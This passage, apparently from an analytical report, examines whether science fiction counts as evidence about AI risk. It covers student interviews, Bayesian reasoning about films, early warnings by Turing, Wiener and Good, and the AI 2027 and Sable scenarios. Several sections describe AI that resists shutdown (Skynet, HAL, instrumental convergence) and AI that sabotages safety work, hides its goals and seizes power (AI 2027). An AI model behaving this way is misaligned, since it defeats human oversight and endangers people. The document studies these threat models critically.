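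The students' bad futures had new rulers and a new social order, while their good futures were much like the present with better appliances. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap". More than half of the students said the bad future was easier to imagine, and one said films show it more often because it offers "more potential for drama". Some said the good future was easier, at least one of them because it seemed more likely and more desirable. Vicsek and Pinter suspect wishful thinking in some of these answers.

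### Imagining a film without expecting it

Most of the students thought the film plots were unlikely to come true as shown, and if they expected anything similar, they usually placed it 100 to 200 years away. They considered robots that help around the house much more achievable. This is a problem for the simplest version of the availability heuristic, in which people expect whatever they can easily imagine. The students knew that these vivid images came from films, and they seem to have allowed for that.

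However, only six of the 60 students called science fiction entirely unrealistic, and two called it highly realistic. They usually thought the films exaggerate a real problem. For example, a student might expect people to become too dependent on machines, but not to be enslaved by them.

This is a reasonable way to read a film, but it still starts from its plot. Imagining a smaller, later revolt does not help someone think of a danger that involves no revolt. It could also make them too confident if the real danger were as large as the film's or arrived much sooner.

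Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without being asked about it, although 45 did not like the genre. Eight said that it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight had also brought it up. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," one student said. This supports the idea that surveys comparing viewers with non-viewers miss some of the films' influence. Whether people mention fiction also depends heavily on the question. Hardly anyone in the British survey mentioned it when describing AI to a friend, which is much easier to do without a story than describing the distant future.

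Mentioning a film does not prove that it changed someone's mind. A few students had become more positive about AI because they found the films' portrayal of it too negative.

### How far the interviews can be trusted

Vicsek and Pinter warn that their small sample does not represent Hungarians, or even young Hungarians. The students were educated, lived in a large city and had no technical training. Earlier studies have produced conflicting results about how age affects fear of AI. Liang and Lee's American survey suggests that younger and more educated people are less afraid, while an Italian study by Laura Sartori and Giulia Bocca found much more fear among people born between 1997 and 2003. Because Hollywood is influential in Hungary, students in other Western countries would plausibly name the same films, but interviews there would have to confirm it.

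The interviews also can't show that science fiction caused the imagination gap. People may find any bad future easier to describe, because one failure can ruin a society, while a good society needs many things to go right at once. People also agree more about what they want to avoid than about what they want. A student can describe a robot war without saying who owns the robots or how the government taxes them, but a detailed account of a good future would raise those questions.

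An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could give some students a detailed, believable story about a good future with AI and give others an unrelated story. A few weeks later, they could ask both groups to describe a different good future. If the first group gave much richer descriptions, a lack of stories would be at least part of the problem.

The Future of Life Institute has held contests for short stories set in a plausible and positive 2045. Vicsek and Pinter prefer "backcasting", in which a group agrees on a future it wants and works backwards to the steps that would lead there. They argue that people who cannot picture a good alternative will find it hard to discuss or work towards one. Cave and colleagues found that 62% of survey respondents felt unable to influence how AI develops, but did not ask them whether they could imagine a future they wanted.

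### After people had used AI for themselves

The students in the second group of interviews relied less on films. Many had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney, and they talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. Students in the first group often assumed that AI would not be capable of real artistic work for a long time, if ever. By 2024, hardly anyone assumed this, and some worried that AI was already doing such work.

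Using AI affected students differently. Some thought a fluent chatbot made the films more believable, while others thought it showed how much the films exaggerated. In an earlier study by Ulrike Bruckenberger and colleagues, people who met a real robot also adjusted their earlier expectations and fears. But the two groups in Budapest were different students, interviewed about three years apart, and news coverage of AI had also changed, so the students' own use of AI may not fully explain the change.

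Personal experience with AI also did little to close the imagination gap. *Az AI-katasztrófáról kész történeteink vannak, de a pozitív jövőt nehezen tudjuk elképzelni*, an article about the interviews published in the Hungarian online magazine Qubit, points out that using a chatbot can show people what it does, but not what a society should use it for. Many students in the second group still described the good future as a more convenient, more automated version of the present.

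The attitude surveys described here took place between 2013 and 2023, so they cannot show how worried the public is in 2026. Most respondents had probably never had a long conversation with an AI system. Qubit reports that warnings about existential danger from AI became prominent in the media in autumn 2026, and notes that AI companies can have an interest in such warnings because the warnings make the technology seem more important. People who fear AI today may have picked up the fear from a film, a company's warning or their own use of a chatbot. A new survey would have to ask about all three to measure how much of the fear came from fiction.

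## Whether a story can count for or against a danger

Someone who learned to fear AI from a film may still be right to fear it. Psychologists can sometimes find out where a belief came from, but its origin doesn't settle whether it is true. People on both sides of the AI debate still treat a danger's appearance in fiction as evidence. Some bring up *The Terminator* as though it had shown what AI will do, while others dismiss the danger as science fiction.

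### Yudkowsky's objection to arguing from films

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has warned about advanced AI for more than two decades, coined the phrase "generalization from fictional evidence" in a 2003 talk and explained his objection to the practice in a 2007 essay. When he tried to bring up advanced AI, people first mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots more than half the time. He thinks starting from these stories misleads even people who don't believe them.

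Yudkowsky begins by arguing that storytellers try to hold an audience rather than make accurate forecasts. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly dies out, without warning and with nothing to replace it. Such an extinction may be much more probable than human heroes defeating an army of robots, but few people would enjoy watching it.

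Yudkowsky thinks viewers could not fully correct for this by discounting heroic endings, because an author also has to choose one definite outcome. An analyst can give the stock market a 60% chance of rising, while a novelist has to make it rise or fall. Letting dice decide the plot would not help, since readers would still see a single result with no probability attached.

The chosen outcome comes with many details, and a title makes them seem like one idea. To ask whether the future will be like *The Matrix* is to ask whether machines will defeat humanity, keep people alive, store them in pods and feed them a simulation. Each added detail makes the whole less probable, as with the seven steps to an accidental nuclear war. Most of the work in thinking about the future lies in deciding which few of the countless possibilities deserve attention, and a person who starts from a film skips that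 work. (The conjunction fallacy makes the skipped step hard to notice.)

Yudkowsky's last premise is that people stay anchored to the story. Journalists asked him whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, a choice that leaves out nearly every possible future. Others objected to building a very intelligent machine because one had caused a nuclear war in *The Terminator*, which they cited much as they might cite a real war. Yudkowsky once did the same. When someone mentioned a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence that brain implants would not make people much more intelligent, he protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realized that he was defending the abilities of someone who did not exist.

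The premises about authors are hard to dispute. The premise about audiences is an empirical claim, and the interviews in Budapest only partly support it. Most of the students knew that film plots were unlikely to come true, but many still described the future as a milder version of such a plot.

### What the existence of a film adds to the odds

Bayes's rule makes the objection more precise. Evidence supports a claim only if it is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable, and a person should multiply their odds by it:

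odds after = odds before × P(film exists | danger is real) / P(film exists | danger is not real)

Suppose someone gives a robot revolt a 5% chance. Studios make films about robot revolts because audiences pay to see them, and they would do so whether or not a revolt was likely. The films are about equally probable in either case, so their existence leaves the estimate at 5%. Hollywood has filmed both asteroid strikes, which happen, and the giant ants of *Them!* (1954), which could not exist because an insect of that size could not support its body or supply it with enough oxygen.

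| Likelihood ratio | What a 5% estimate becomes |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 1 | 5% |
| 1.1 | 5.5% |
| 2 | 9.5% |
| 10 | 34% |

The ratio could be a little above 1 if screenwriters listen to experts. In an invented example, experts have an 80% chance of being worried if a danger is real and a 30% chance if it is not. A studio has a 90% chance of making the film if experts are worried and an 80% chance if they are not. The film then has an 88% chance of existing if the danger is real and an 83% chance if it is not. The ratio is 1.06, which raises an estimated 5% chance that the danger is real to 5.3%.

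Someone who learned directly that the experts were worried would have much better evidence. The ratio would be 80 to 30, or about 2.7, and the estimate would rise to 12%. The film would then add nothing, because in this example only the experts' worry connects the film with the danger, so counting both would mean counting the same opinion twice.

To judge how reliable science fiction's predictions are, one would have to count the failures as well as the successes that its admirers often cite. One success is John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*, which described a program that spreads through a network by itself, years before computer worms became a nuisance. The failures include stories in which starship pilots navigate by slide rule.

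### What readers can learn from an invented case

A story can describe a danger that its readers had never considered. A reader might know of three ways civilization could collapse this century, give each a 1% chance and assume there are no others. A novel then describes a fourth, which the reader, on reflection, considers about as likely as the rest. If the four don't overlap, the total should rise from 3% to 4%. The likelihood ratio doesn't apply here, because the reader had no earlier estimate of the fourth danger to multiply by it. A more cautious reader who had already set aside 1% for dangers nobody had mentioned could assign that 1% to the new danger and leave the total unchanged.

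The reader in this example got the possibility from the novel but had to judge its probability, the 1%, using whatever else they knew.

Fiction can also work as a thought experiment, a comparison developed by the philosopher Catherine Elgin. Galileo showed, without dropping anything, that the assumption that heavy things fall faster contradicts itself. He imagined tying a light stone to a heavy one. On that assumption, the light stone should slow the heavy one down, yet the pair weighs more than either stone and so should fall faster than both. Similarly, *2001* doesn't have to be true for a viewer to work out that HAL can't complete its mission if the crew disconnect it, and that a machine built to complete the mission might therefore try to stop them.

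An author can also make one event lead to another in a story when it would not in reality. The machines in *The Matrix* use people for energy, but people take in more energy as food than their bodies could supply. The audience has to check each step to notice such errors, and a good film gives them little time to do it.

Even sound reasoning of this kind only shows what would happen under certain conditions. Suppose a viewer decides that a machine like HAL would have a 50% chance of resisting disconnection if someone built it and gave it control of a spaceship. If the chance of someone doing both is 2%, the chance of the whole sequence is 1%. Thinking about the film may have improved the 50% estimate, but the 2% estimate has to come from engineering, economics and politics.

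*Storylistening* (Dillon and Craig, 2022) makes the broadest case for using stories as evidence. Sarah Dillon is a professor of literature at Cambridge, and Claire Craig once directed the British government's science office. They want official advisers to consult experts on narrative as well as scientists. They argue that stories can offer new points of view on a problem, reveal how groups see themselves, model how something works, and help people anticipate possible futures. Their 2021 book discusses these four uses at length.

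The last two bear most directly on probability. A model can help people estimate what would follow from a given event, and considering a wider range of futures can keep them from overlooking one. Dillon and Craig mention that the film *Contagion* helped Matt Hancock, Britain's health secretary early in the Covid-19 pandemic, see the importance of an early vaccine strategy. The film could do that because it showed what people need once a pandemic starts, but he could not have learned from it in 2019 how likely a pandemic was.

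A new point of view may change which harms people care about without changing how likely those harms are. Group identity, however, can change the likelihood itself. According to Dillon and Craig, stories influence what AI researchers study and which careers they choose. If a film inspired engineers to build something like HAL, it would make the danger more likely, but it would not be evidence that the danger was already likely.

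Dillon and Craig also call any scientific model a form of fiction, because it represents the world only indirectly. The comparison is limited when it comes to estimating probabilities, because a climate scientist can change one number, run the model a thousand times and compare the results with past temperatures, while a novelist has no such way to find out how often the plot would end differently. Dillon and Craig do insist on a similar check, in which experts assess whether a story's particular events support a general conclusion, and they say that not all stories are equally valuable in this respect.

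### "That's just science fiction"

Films can also lead people to dismiss a danger. U.S. News & World Report introduced its interview with Norbert Wiener, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, by asking whether humanlike computer brains were "just science fiction". Wiener, a mathematician, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. (He is not the Wiener who wrote about rare catastrophes.) He replied that computers could definitely get the upper hand over people if people didn't take a realistic attitude, and blamed the danger on intellectual laziness.

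If studios are equally likely to make films about robot revolts whether or not the danger is real, the films are no reason to raise or lower a 5% estimate of it. They would be a reason to lower it only if studios preferred unreal dangers. For example, if studios were half as likely to make the films when the danger was real as when it was not (a likelihood ratio of 0.5), the estimate would fall to 2.6%.

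Dismissing a danger because it comes from science fiction is partly reasonable, since most science fiction plots never happen. Someone who knows only that a danger comes from a film should start with a low estimate of its probability. They should revise that estimate once they hear an argument for the danger, and they shouldn't then lower it again because of the film, since they have already allowed for it. The low estimate is also for the detailed plot, including its time travel and its heroine, and a broader danger can be much more probable than any one plot about it.

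### The argument from origins

A stronger form of the dismissal is that if people fear an AI catastrophe because of fiction, and would have feared it whether or not AI was dangerous, their fear is not evidence about whether AI is dangerous. Heffernan (2023) makes this case against the AI industry's own warnings in *Orga is not Mecha*, arguing that the idea of autonomous machines taking over comes from "fiction not science" and distracts from real harms such as surveillance, biased data and the industry's damage to the environment.

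Heffernan's main evidence comes from 1951, when the British computing pioneer Alan Turing suggested that machines would eventually take control and referred to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. In the novel, a society destroys 271 years' worth of inventions for fear that machines will evolve and rule it. Butler later explained that he had been illustrating a "specious misuse of analogy" by applying Darwin's theory of living things to machines. Heffernan concludes that Turing took a joke literally and passed the mistake on.

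Other writers apply the argument to the public. *Why the Endless Techno-Apocalyptica in Modern Sci-Fi?* (2022) claims that relentlessly dystopian novels, films and television strongly influence what the public and politicians think about AI. An article in an American law journal uses the same argument to urge caution about pausing or licensing AI development. It argues that policymakers should first allow for the distorting influence of science fiction, because a moratorium could be hard to lift and licensing could stifle innovation. Both costs may be real, but their size does not depend on whether fiction has influenced opinion. Liang and Lee also found only a very weak link between watching science fiction and fearing AI, which gives little support to the premise that fiction causes the public's fear.

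Even if the premise were true, the argument would prove less than its users want. Showing that a belief has a bad cause removes a piece of evidence for the danger but doesn't supply evidence of safety. In the invented example, a person's estimate rose from 5% to 12% on learning that experts were worried. If that person then discovered that the experts had caught their worry entirely from films, they should go back to 5% but would have no reason to go lower.

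People also have good ideas for bad reasons. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the structure because experiments support it, regardless of how he thought of it.

The same argument applies to people who aren't worried. Kelsey Piper, a journalist who writes about AI risk, thinks that films about robots with guns have damaged work on the subject by making it seem ridiculous. If she is right, some people's confidence that AI is safe also comes from fiction and deserves just as little trust. Heffernan suggests that the industry's true believers fear rogue machines because they can't face their own responsibility for environmental harm. She offers no test of this, and even if it were correct, it wouldn't show that the machines were safe.

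### Arguments that can stand without the stories

Three early warnings all refer to fiction. A reader can test how much each one depends on it by crossing out the stories and seeing whether anything remains.

*Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) quotes two BBC broadcasts that Turing made in 1951. In a passage from one of them that doesn't refer to fiction, Turing said that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do, and that people would feel humbled even if they could keep it subservient by switching off the power "at strategic moments". He compared this with the possibility that pigs or rats might overtake humanity, which nobody worries about because it would take millions of years. He thought the machines would almost certainly arrive within a thousand years if they arrived at all.

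Turing mentioned *Erewhon* in the other broadcast, where he said that thinking machines would soon surpass human abilities, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. None of the steps in this argument depends on the novel. Butler's disputed analogy was about evolution, whereas Turing was thinking of machines that learn. The argument does have a gap unrelated to Butler, which is that Turing didn't explain how greater intelligence would lead to control.

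Gonçalves also doubts that Turing was a naive reader. On his interpretation, Turing was also writing satire, aimed at intellectuals who feared losing their privileged position, although he did believe that such machines were possible. This interpretation makes the broadcast a less straightforward warning than people often assume, and makes it less likely that Turing missed Butler's joke.

Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued from an existing IBM program that played checkers and adjusted its strategy by studying earlier games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that the designers of a learning machine may not understand how it reaches its decisions, or may understand too late to intervene because it works so fast. He therefore argued that anyone who uses such a machine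 must be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

He gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner is bankrupted by unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production. A more serious example was a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war. Like the people who built it, the machine would lack precedents, because enough real wars to train it would probably have wiped out humanity. It would have to learn from war games, and if the scoring rules didn't match what the country wanted, it might win on points and destroy the country.

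Norbert Wiener also mentioned Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might take control. He cited the sorcerer's apprentice, a genie from the *Arabian Nights* and W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. These stories make it easier to grasp how a servant who takes orders literally can ruin his master. But Wiener's evidence was the checkers program, and his factory example makes the same point without magic. He described how things could go wrong but did not estimate how likely that was.

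Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, gave the shortest argument. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction, and added that science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously.

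The doubtful step in this argument is the explosion in capability. If each machine is 10% better than the last, 50 rounds of redesign produce one more than 100 times as capable. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. The outcome depends on how hard it is to keep improving a machine, which we can't learn from a novel or a history of novels.

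Good also influenced the cinema. According to Muehlhauser (2012), he had described an intelligence explosion by 1959, nine years before *2001* was released. Stanley Kubrick consulted him while making the film, as well as Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Kubrick came away believing that most advanced computer theorists expected intelligent machines to develop emotions such as fear, love and hate. Heffernan describes this as a circle in which fiction inspires scientists who inspire more fiction. The circle is a good reason not to count *2001* as independent support for Good's views, but it doesn't make his reasoning wrong.

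The three men are also not fully independent witnesses, since two of them were colleagues and at least two had Butler in mind. That would matter a great deal if people had to take their word for it, but anyone can examine the premises.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down what guests on an American podcast argued about AI. Among 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 were optimistic and the rest were neutral. The two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and in their beliefs about cause and effect. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, agreed on the current state of the technology and on how bad extinction would be, but disagreed about how fast AI would improve and whether people could recover from its failures. The researchers analysed only what the guests said, which may not be what first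 convinced them. Even if a film first made some guests afraid, they have since given reasons that other people can check.

### How far AI risk resembles *The Terminator*

In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the pseudonymous writer skluug argues that concern about AI does resemble *The Terminator*, and that it is bad strategy for people who worry about AI to deny this, as they often do. The essay reduces the case for concern to two claims that are also premises of the film: people may create AI more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals.

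Skluug answers the usual objection, that real AI would not hate people, by pointing out that Skynet isn't motivated by hatred either. That objection is part of why Yudkowsky has complained about Terminator pictures in newspapers. In the first film, Skynet attacks because it sees all humans as a threat, and in the second it fights back when people try to switch it off. Researchers call the underlying idea instrumental convergence: systems with very different goals may all have reason to avoid shutdown and gain resources, because doing so helps with almost any goal.

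The essay concedes that the film's time travel is absurd and that its war between humans and machines is too evenly matched. A system much more intelligent than people would presumably defeat a few resistance fighters, so the real danger, if it exists, could be worse than the one in the film. Other researchers expect the danger to develop differently, for example through many AI systems that gradually gain influence over resources and armed forces.

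Matthew Yglesias, whose interview with Piper prompted the essay, agrees with it in *The case for Terminator analogies*. He adds that devoted fans know the story is about an AI system nobody can control, but people who saw the films once 20 years ago remember Arnold Schwarzenegger getting into fights. The comparison will therefore inform some listeners and mislead others.

The resemblance is real in the respects that skluug lists, so a critic who shows that cyborgs can't travel through time has not refuted either of the two premises. But the resemblance gives no further reason to believe them. *Against most AI risk analogies* warns that such comparisons are constantly mistaken for arguments and can suggest a detailed, credible model of AI where none exists.

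The essay comes close to that mistake in claiming that people write stories about AI turning on humanity because AI might really do so. If that were the main reason, the likelihood ratio would be well above 1. But Čapek wrote about a robot revolt in 1920, before anyone had built an electronic computer, and Frankenstein, in which the creature turns on its maker, was published in 1818. Writers evidently find the plot attractive even without any evidence about AI.

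### How asteroids stopped being a joke

People once laughed at the danger of asteroid impact, but scientists later learned to measure it. In 1891 the American geologist Grove Karl Gilbert studied what is now called Meteor Crater, in Arizona, and decided that a steam explosion had probably made it. In 1960 Eugene Shoemaker and his colleagues reported finding coesite there, a mineral that forms under enormous pressure, which an impact could produce but a steam explosion could not. Geologists later identified many more impact craters and used their ages and sizes to estimate roughly how often impacts happen.

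Astronomers seeking money to search for dangerous asteroids still complained of a "giggle factor." Then, in July 1994, astronomers watched through telescopes as fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 struck Jupiter and left dark marks as wide as the Earth. That month, a committee of the House of Representatives asked NASA to plan a search for large objects that might hit the Earth.

The comet was evidence in a way that no film could be. Suppose one theory holds that a comet like this strikes Jupiter about once a century, and another that it happens once in 100,000 years. The chance of seeing at least one strike in 50 years of good observation is about 39% on the first theory and 0.05% on the second, which gives a likelihood ratio of nearly 800. (Jupiter's gravity draws in far more comets than the Earth's does, so the Earth's own rate has to come from its craters and from surveys of nearby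 objects.)

In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, and by 2011 it had done so. An object of that size hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years, which is a 0.02% chance per century. If none of the asteroids found is on course to hit, the chance for the next century falls to about 0.002%. The surveys showed that the danger was real in general and lowered the estimate for the near future, neither of which a film could have done.

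Fiction did play a part. The search took its name, Spaceguard, from Arthur C. Clarke's 1973 novel *Rendezvous with Rama*. In an interview that skluug quotes, Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, credits the comet and then the 1998 films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* with building public support. Jonathan Wiener thought that Hollywood's asteroids made the real danger seem silly. Neither offers audience data, but the comet seems more likely than the films to have been the main cause, because Congress had taken up the subject four years before they came out.

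A person who dismissed the danger from asteroids in 1970 because it belonged in science fiction would have been wrong. That doesn't make the next danger people laugh at real, since giant ants belonged in science fiction too. People had to examine craters or work out how an insect breathes to find out whether each danger was real.

AI risk can't be measured as a frequency, the way asteroid risk was from craters, because there are no past AI takeovers to count. Researchers can still test whether AI systems behave as the arguments for that risk require, for example whether they pursue a badly stated goal at their users' expense or resist being switched off. Either result would change the estimate for one step of the argument, but the later steps would still need their own evidence.

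## AI catastrophe scenarios written as forecasts

Unlike most screenwriters, some researchers and analysts claim to know what AI will do. They present these claims as stories, with invented companies, named months and a crisis that readers follow from the inside. Two examples from 2025 are *AI 2027*, a scenario published on a website, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book with a long story in the middle. In February 2026 an investment research firm published a memo written as though from 2028.

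Readers may find these texts harder to doubt than a film. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) uses the term "sociotechnical fictions" for imagined futures that people don't recognize as fiction because they come from within science and technology. The paper is theoretical and mainly criticizes the promises that attract investors to AI companies. But a warning could mislead people in the same way if they mistake an invented event for a finding because it appears next to a real statistic.

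### What happens in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had left OpenAI in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025).

*AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, an invented American company whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. By early 2027 they can do nearly all of its programming, and China steals the leading model. Each system helps build a better one, and by the end of 2027 OpenBrain has superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best humans at every intellectual task. Researchers find signs that the AI is sabotaging their safety work, and someone leaks a memo about it to the *New York Times*. A committee of officials and executives then votes on whether to slow down.

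The story has two endings. If the committee votes to continue, the AI designs successors that serve its goals, governments hand over more and more power, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. If the committee votes to slow down, the company switches to a safer design and people survive, though a small group may end up with most of the power.

### Which parts the authors calculated

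Eli Lifland, one of the five authors, said in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast episode about the scenario, that he wrote the first draft in early 2024, more than a year before publication. According to *AI 2027*, the authors wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

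The authors estimated computing power early and used those estimates more or less directly in the story. For 2025 and 2026 they also extended existing trends in algorithms and benchmark scores, and they consider the forecast for those years much better grounded than the rest. From 2027 the AI in the story speeds up its own development, which is much harder to predict. The authors thought the final advance from capable engineer to superhuman AI could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower than they described.

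AI 2027 takes the year in its title from Kokotajlo's median estimate for artificial general intelligence (AGI), rather than from a model. When the team started writing, he thought AGI was as likely as not to arrive by 2027. The team defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. The detailed forecasts of when AI would automate programming, and how fast it would improve afterwards, came late in the project. Moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting, so these forecasts mostly served to explain the team's reasoning.

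Other details are there because a story needs them. Nobody knows what goals an advanced AI would have, so Lifland and his co-authors listed several possibilities and chose one. He recalls giving it a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

### How much depends on the shape of a curve

One forecast of when AI could take over programming is based on a measure from METR, an organization that tests AI models. METR estimates how long skilled people need for various programming tasks and finds the length of task that an AI completes half the time. This length is called the AI's time horizon. If it grows exponentially, each doubling takes as long as the one before.

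Lifland expects the doublings to get faster. An AI that outperformed people on tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling can never reach. He also thinks that going from 100-year to 500-year tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one-minute to five-minute tasks. In the original model, he gave steady doubling and accelerating growth 45% weight each, and slowing growth 10%.

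If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes a fraction r of the previous one's time, infinitely many doublings take T/(1 − r) months, so the total depends heavily on the rate of acceleration. The following figures assume a first doubling of six months. They simplify the real model, which also allows for changes in computing power and efficiency.

| Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for the first four doublings | Time until the horizon is infinite |
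|---|---|---|
| 100% | 24.0 months | Never |
| 99% | 23.6 months | 50 years |
| 95% | 22.3 months | 10 years |
| 90% | 20.6 months | 5 years |
| 80% | 17.7 months | 2.5 years |

After four doublings, the 95% and 90% curves are less than two months apart, a gap that measurement error could easily hide, yet one reaches infinity five years before the other. Past data therefore can't determine the date, and Lifland says he chose the rate partly by intuition about how much harder longer tasks are. He calls the shape of the curve one of the model's two biggest limitations. The other is that people disagree widely about how capable an AI must be to replace programmers.

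Peter Johnson and the pseudonymous writer titotal found problems in the model. Lifland told AXRP that the team changed it in response to some of titotal's points, but he rejected what he saw as titotal's dismissal of this kind of forecasting in general. He had not fully trusted the model himself. It predicted a superhuman programmer by December 2028, while his own median was 2030. In August 2026 he wrote for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, that his own date looked more accurate.

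### What probability the authors gave it

AI 2027's authors described 2027 as their modal year for AGI, the single most likely one, and said their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year can still have a low probability. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 48% later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but there is an 80% chance that AGI will not arrive then, and the median is 2029.

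Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2028 when the scenario came out and later moved to about 2030, while Lifland's moved from about 2031 to about 2035. When Lifland recorded the interview, some months before its release in August 2026, he thought Kokotajlo still gave a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2027. Both men moved their forecasts slightly earlier that summer.

The whole plot is far less likely to come true than its date alone, which the authors accepted in order to be specific. Lifland also pointed out that a story can be unrealistic because every event in it is the most likely one. If some shocking event has a 3% chance of happening each month, the best guess for any given month is that it won't happen. But over three years the chance of at least one such event is 67% (1 − 0.97^36), so a story that never includes one is too calm.

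Many people will remember the scenario's killing in 2030 best. Lifland thinks there is a less than 50% chance that an AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone, even after taking control, because keeping people alive would take very little of its resources. Several of his co-authors put the chance near 50% when they wrote the scenario. They were much more confident that people would have lost control by that point in the story.

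### Why they wrote it month by month

The authors thought many people predicted an AI takeover without working out what would happen. Writing a complete story made them notice questions they had missed. For example, they tried to write a good ending in which people had plenty of time to make AI safe, but they couldn't find a politically believable way to reach it. They kept a hopeful ending that depends on luck, partly to avoid seeming more certain of disaster than they were.

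They also wanted to reach a wide audience. Lifland said a scenario feels more pressing or real than an abstract argument and that more people will read it to the end. This is a good reason to write a story, but experiments on imagined events suggest that the same vividness can make a future seem more probable. Alexander's rewriting made the scenario more absorbing without adding any evidence for it, so there is reason to read it cautiously.

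*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which introduces an interview with Kokotajlo, reports that millions of people read the scenario, including Vice President JD Vance. Kokotajlo also testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, according to his announcement on the AI Futures Project website. The scenario and its lead author therefore reached people in government but, as with the films that presidents watched, this does not show that they changed any decision.

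Many readers focused on the year. Some were annoyed to learn that 2027 was not the authors' median forecast, and in November 2025 the authors added a note to the website saying that they didn't know exactly when AGI would arrive. Lifland acknowledged that putting the date in the title had probably contributed to the misunderstanding.

### How the authors graded their own forecast

When a scenario gives dates, people can check it later. In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* compared the first months of *AI 2027* with reality. It estimated that, on the measures that could be counted, the overall pace of change had been about 65% of the pace in the story.

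| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over other American companies | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The overall figure depends on how the results are combined. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the authors first averaged within each category to keep that subject from dominating. Counting every prediction equally would have given an average of 75% of the predicted pace and a median of 84%. The result for the time horizon also depends on the baseline, because the graph published with the scenario contained an error. Progress was at 66% of the predicted pace when measured against that graph, but at 104% against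 a typical run of the model that matched the story.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the pace in its scenario. This doesn't necessarily mean that AI had sped up since February, because the authors had removed old predictions from the count, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. They also judged their account of mid-2026 to be "more of a miss". In the scenario, China's government has by then begun to merge its AI projects and give them large amounts of computing power, but they saw no sign of this. Their largest error was about public attention to AI. The survey they had chosen to measure it showed no increase, though they suspect that it was a poor choice.

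The grading gives some reason to take the scenario's forecasts about the speed of AI progress seriously, at least over a year or two. It provides almost no evidence about the catastrophic ending, because all the graded predictions concern the period before the AI in the story turns against people. Someone who expected AI to improve just as quickly but stay under control would have predicted similar revenues and test scores.

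For the ending to happen, AI systems would have to develop goals their makers did not intend, hide those goals, pass them on to their successors and gain enough power to act on them. The authors have published a separate analysis of what goals future AI might have, but its claims can't be checked by counting data centres.

### The story of Sable

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September 2025, is largely about the steps that the grading leaves untested. They argue that training an AI does not reliably give it the goals its makers want, and that it will end up with strange preferences instead, much as evolution produced people who like ice cream. Once an AI is powerful enough to defeat humanity, they say, it will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences, and its makers will not get a second try.

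One of the book's three parts tells a story in which an AI called Sable causes human extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares present it as an illustration of the argument they make elsewhere in the book, not as a prediction of particular events. They argue that a person can be confident of losing to a much stronger chess player without knowing which moves will beat them. In their analogy, Sable's actions are one possible sequence of moves.

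Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that the book uses stories in place of evidence throughout. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company, and write that critics accuse them of endangering the world with their work. They point out that even the chapter with the main argument devotes about 800 words to a conversation between two aliens and more than 1,400 to an invented company training an AI called Mink. They found almost no research on real AI systems in that chapter.

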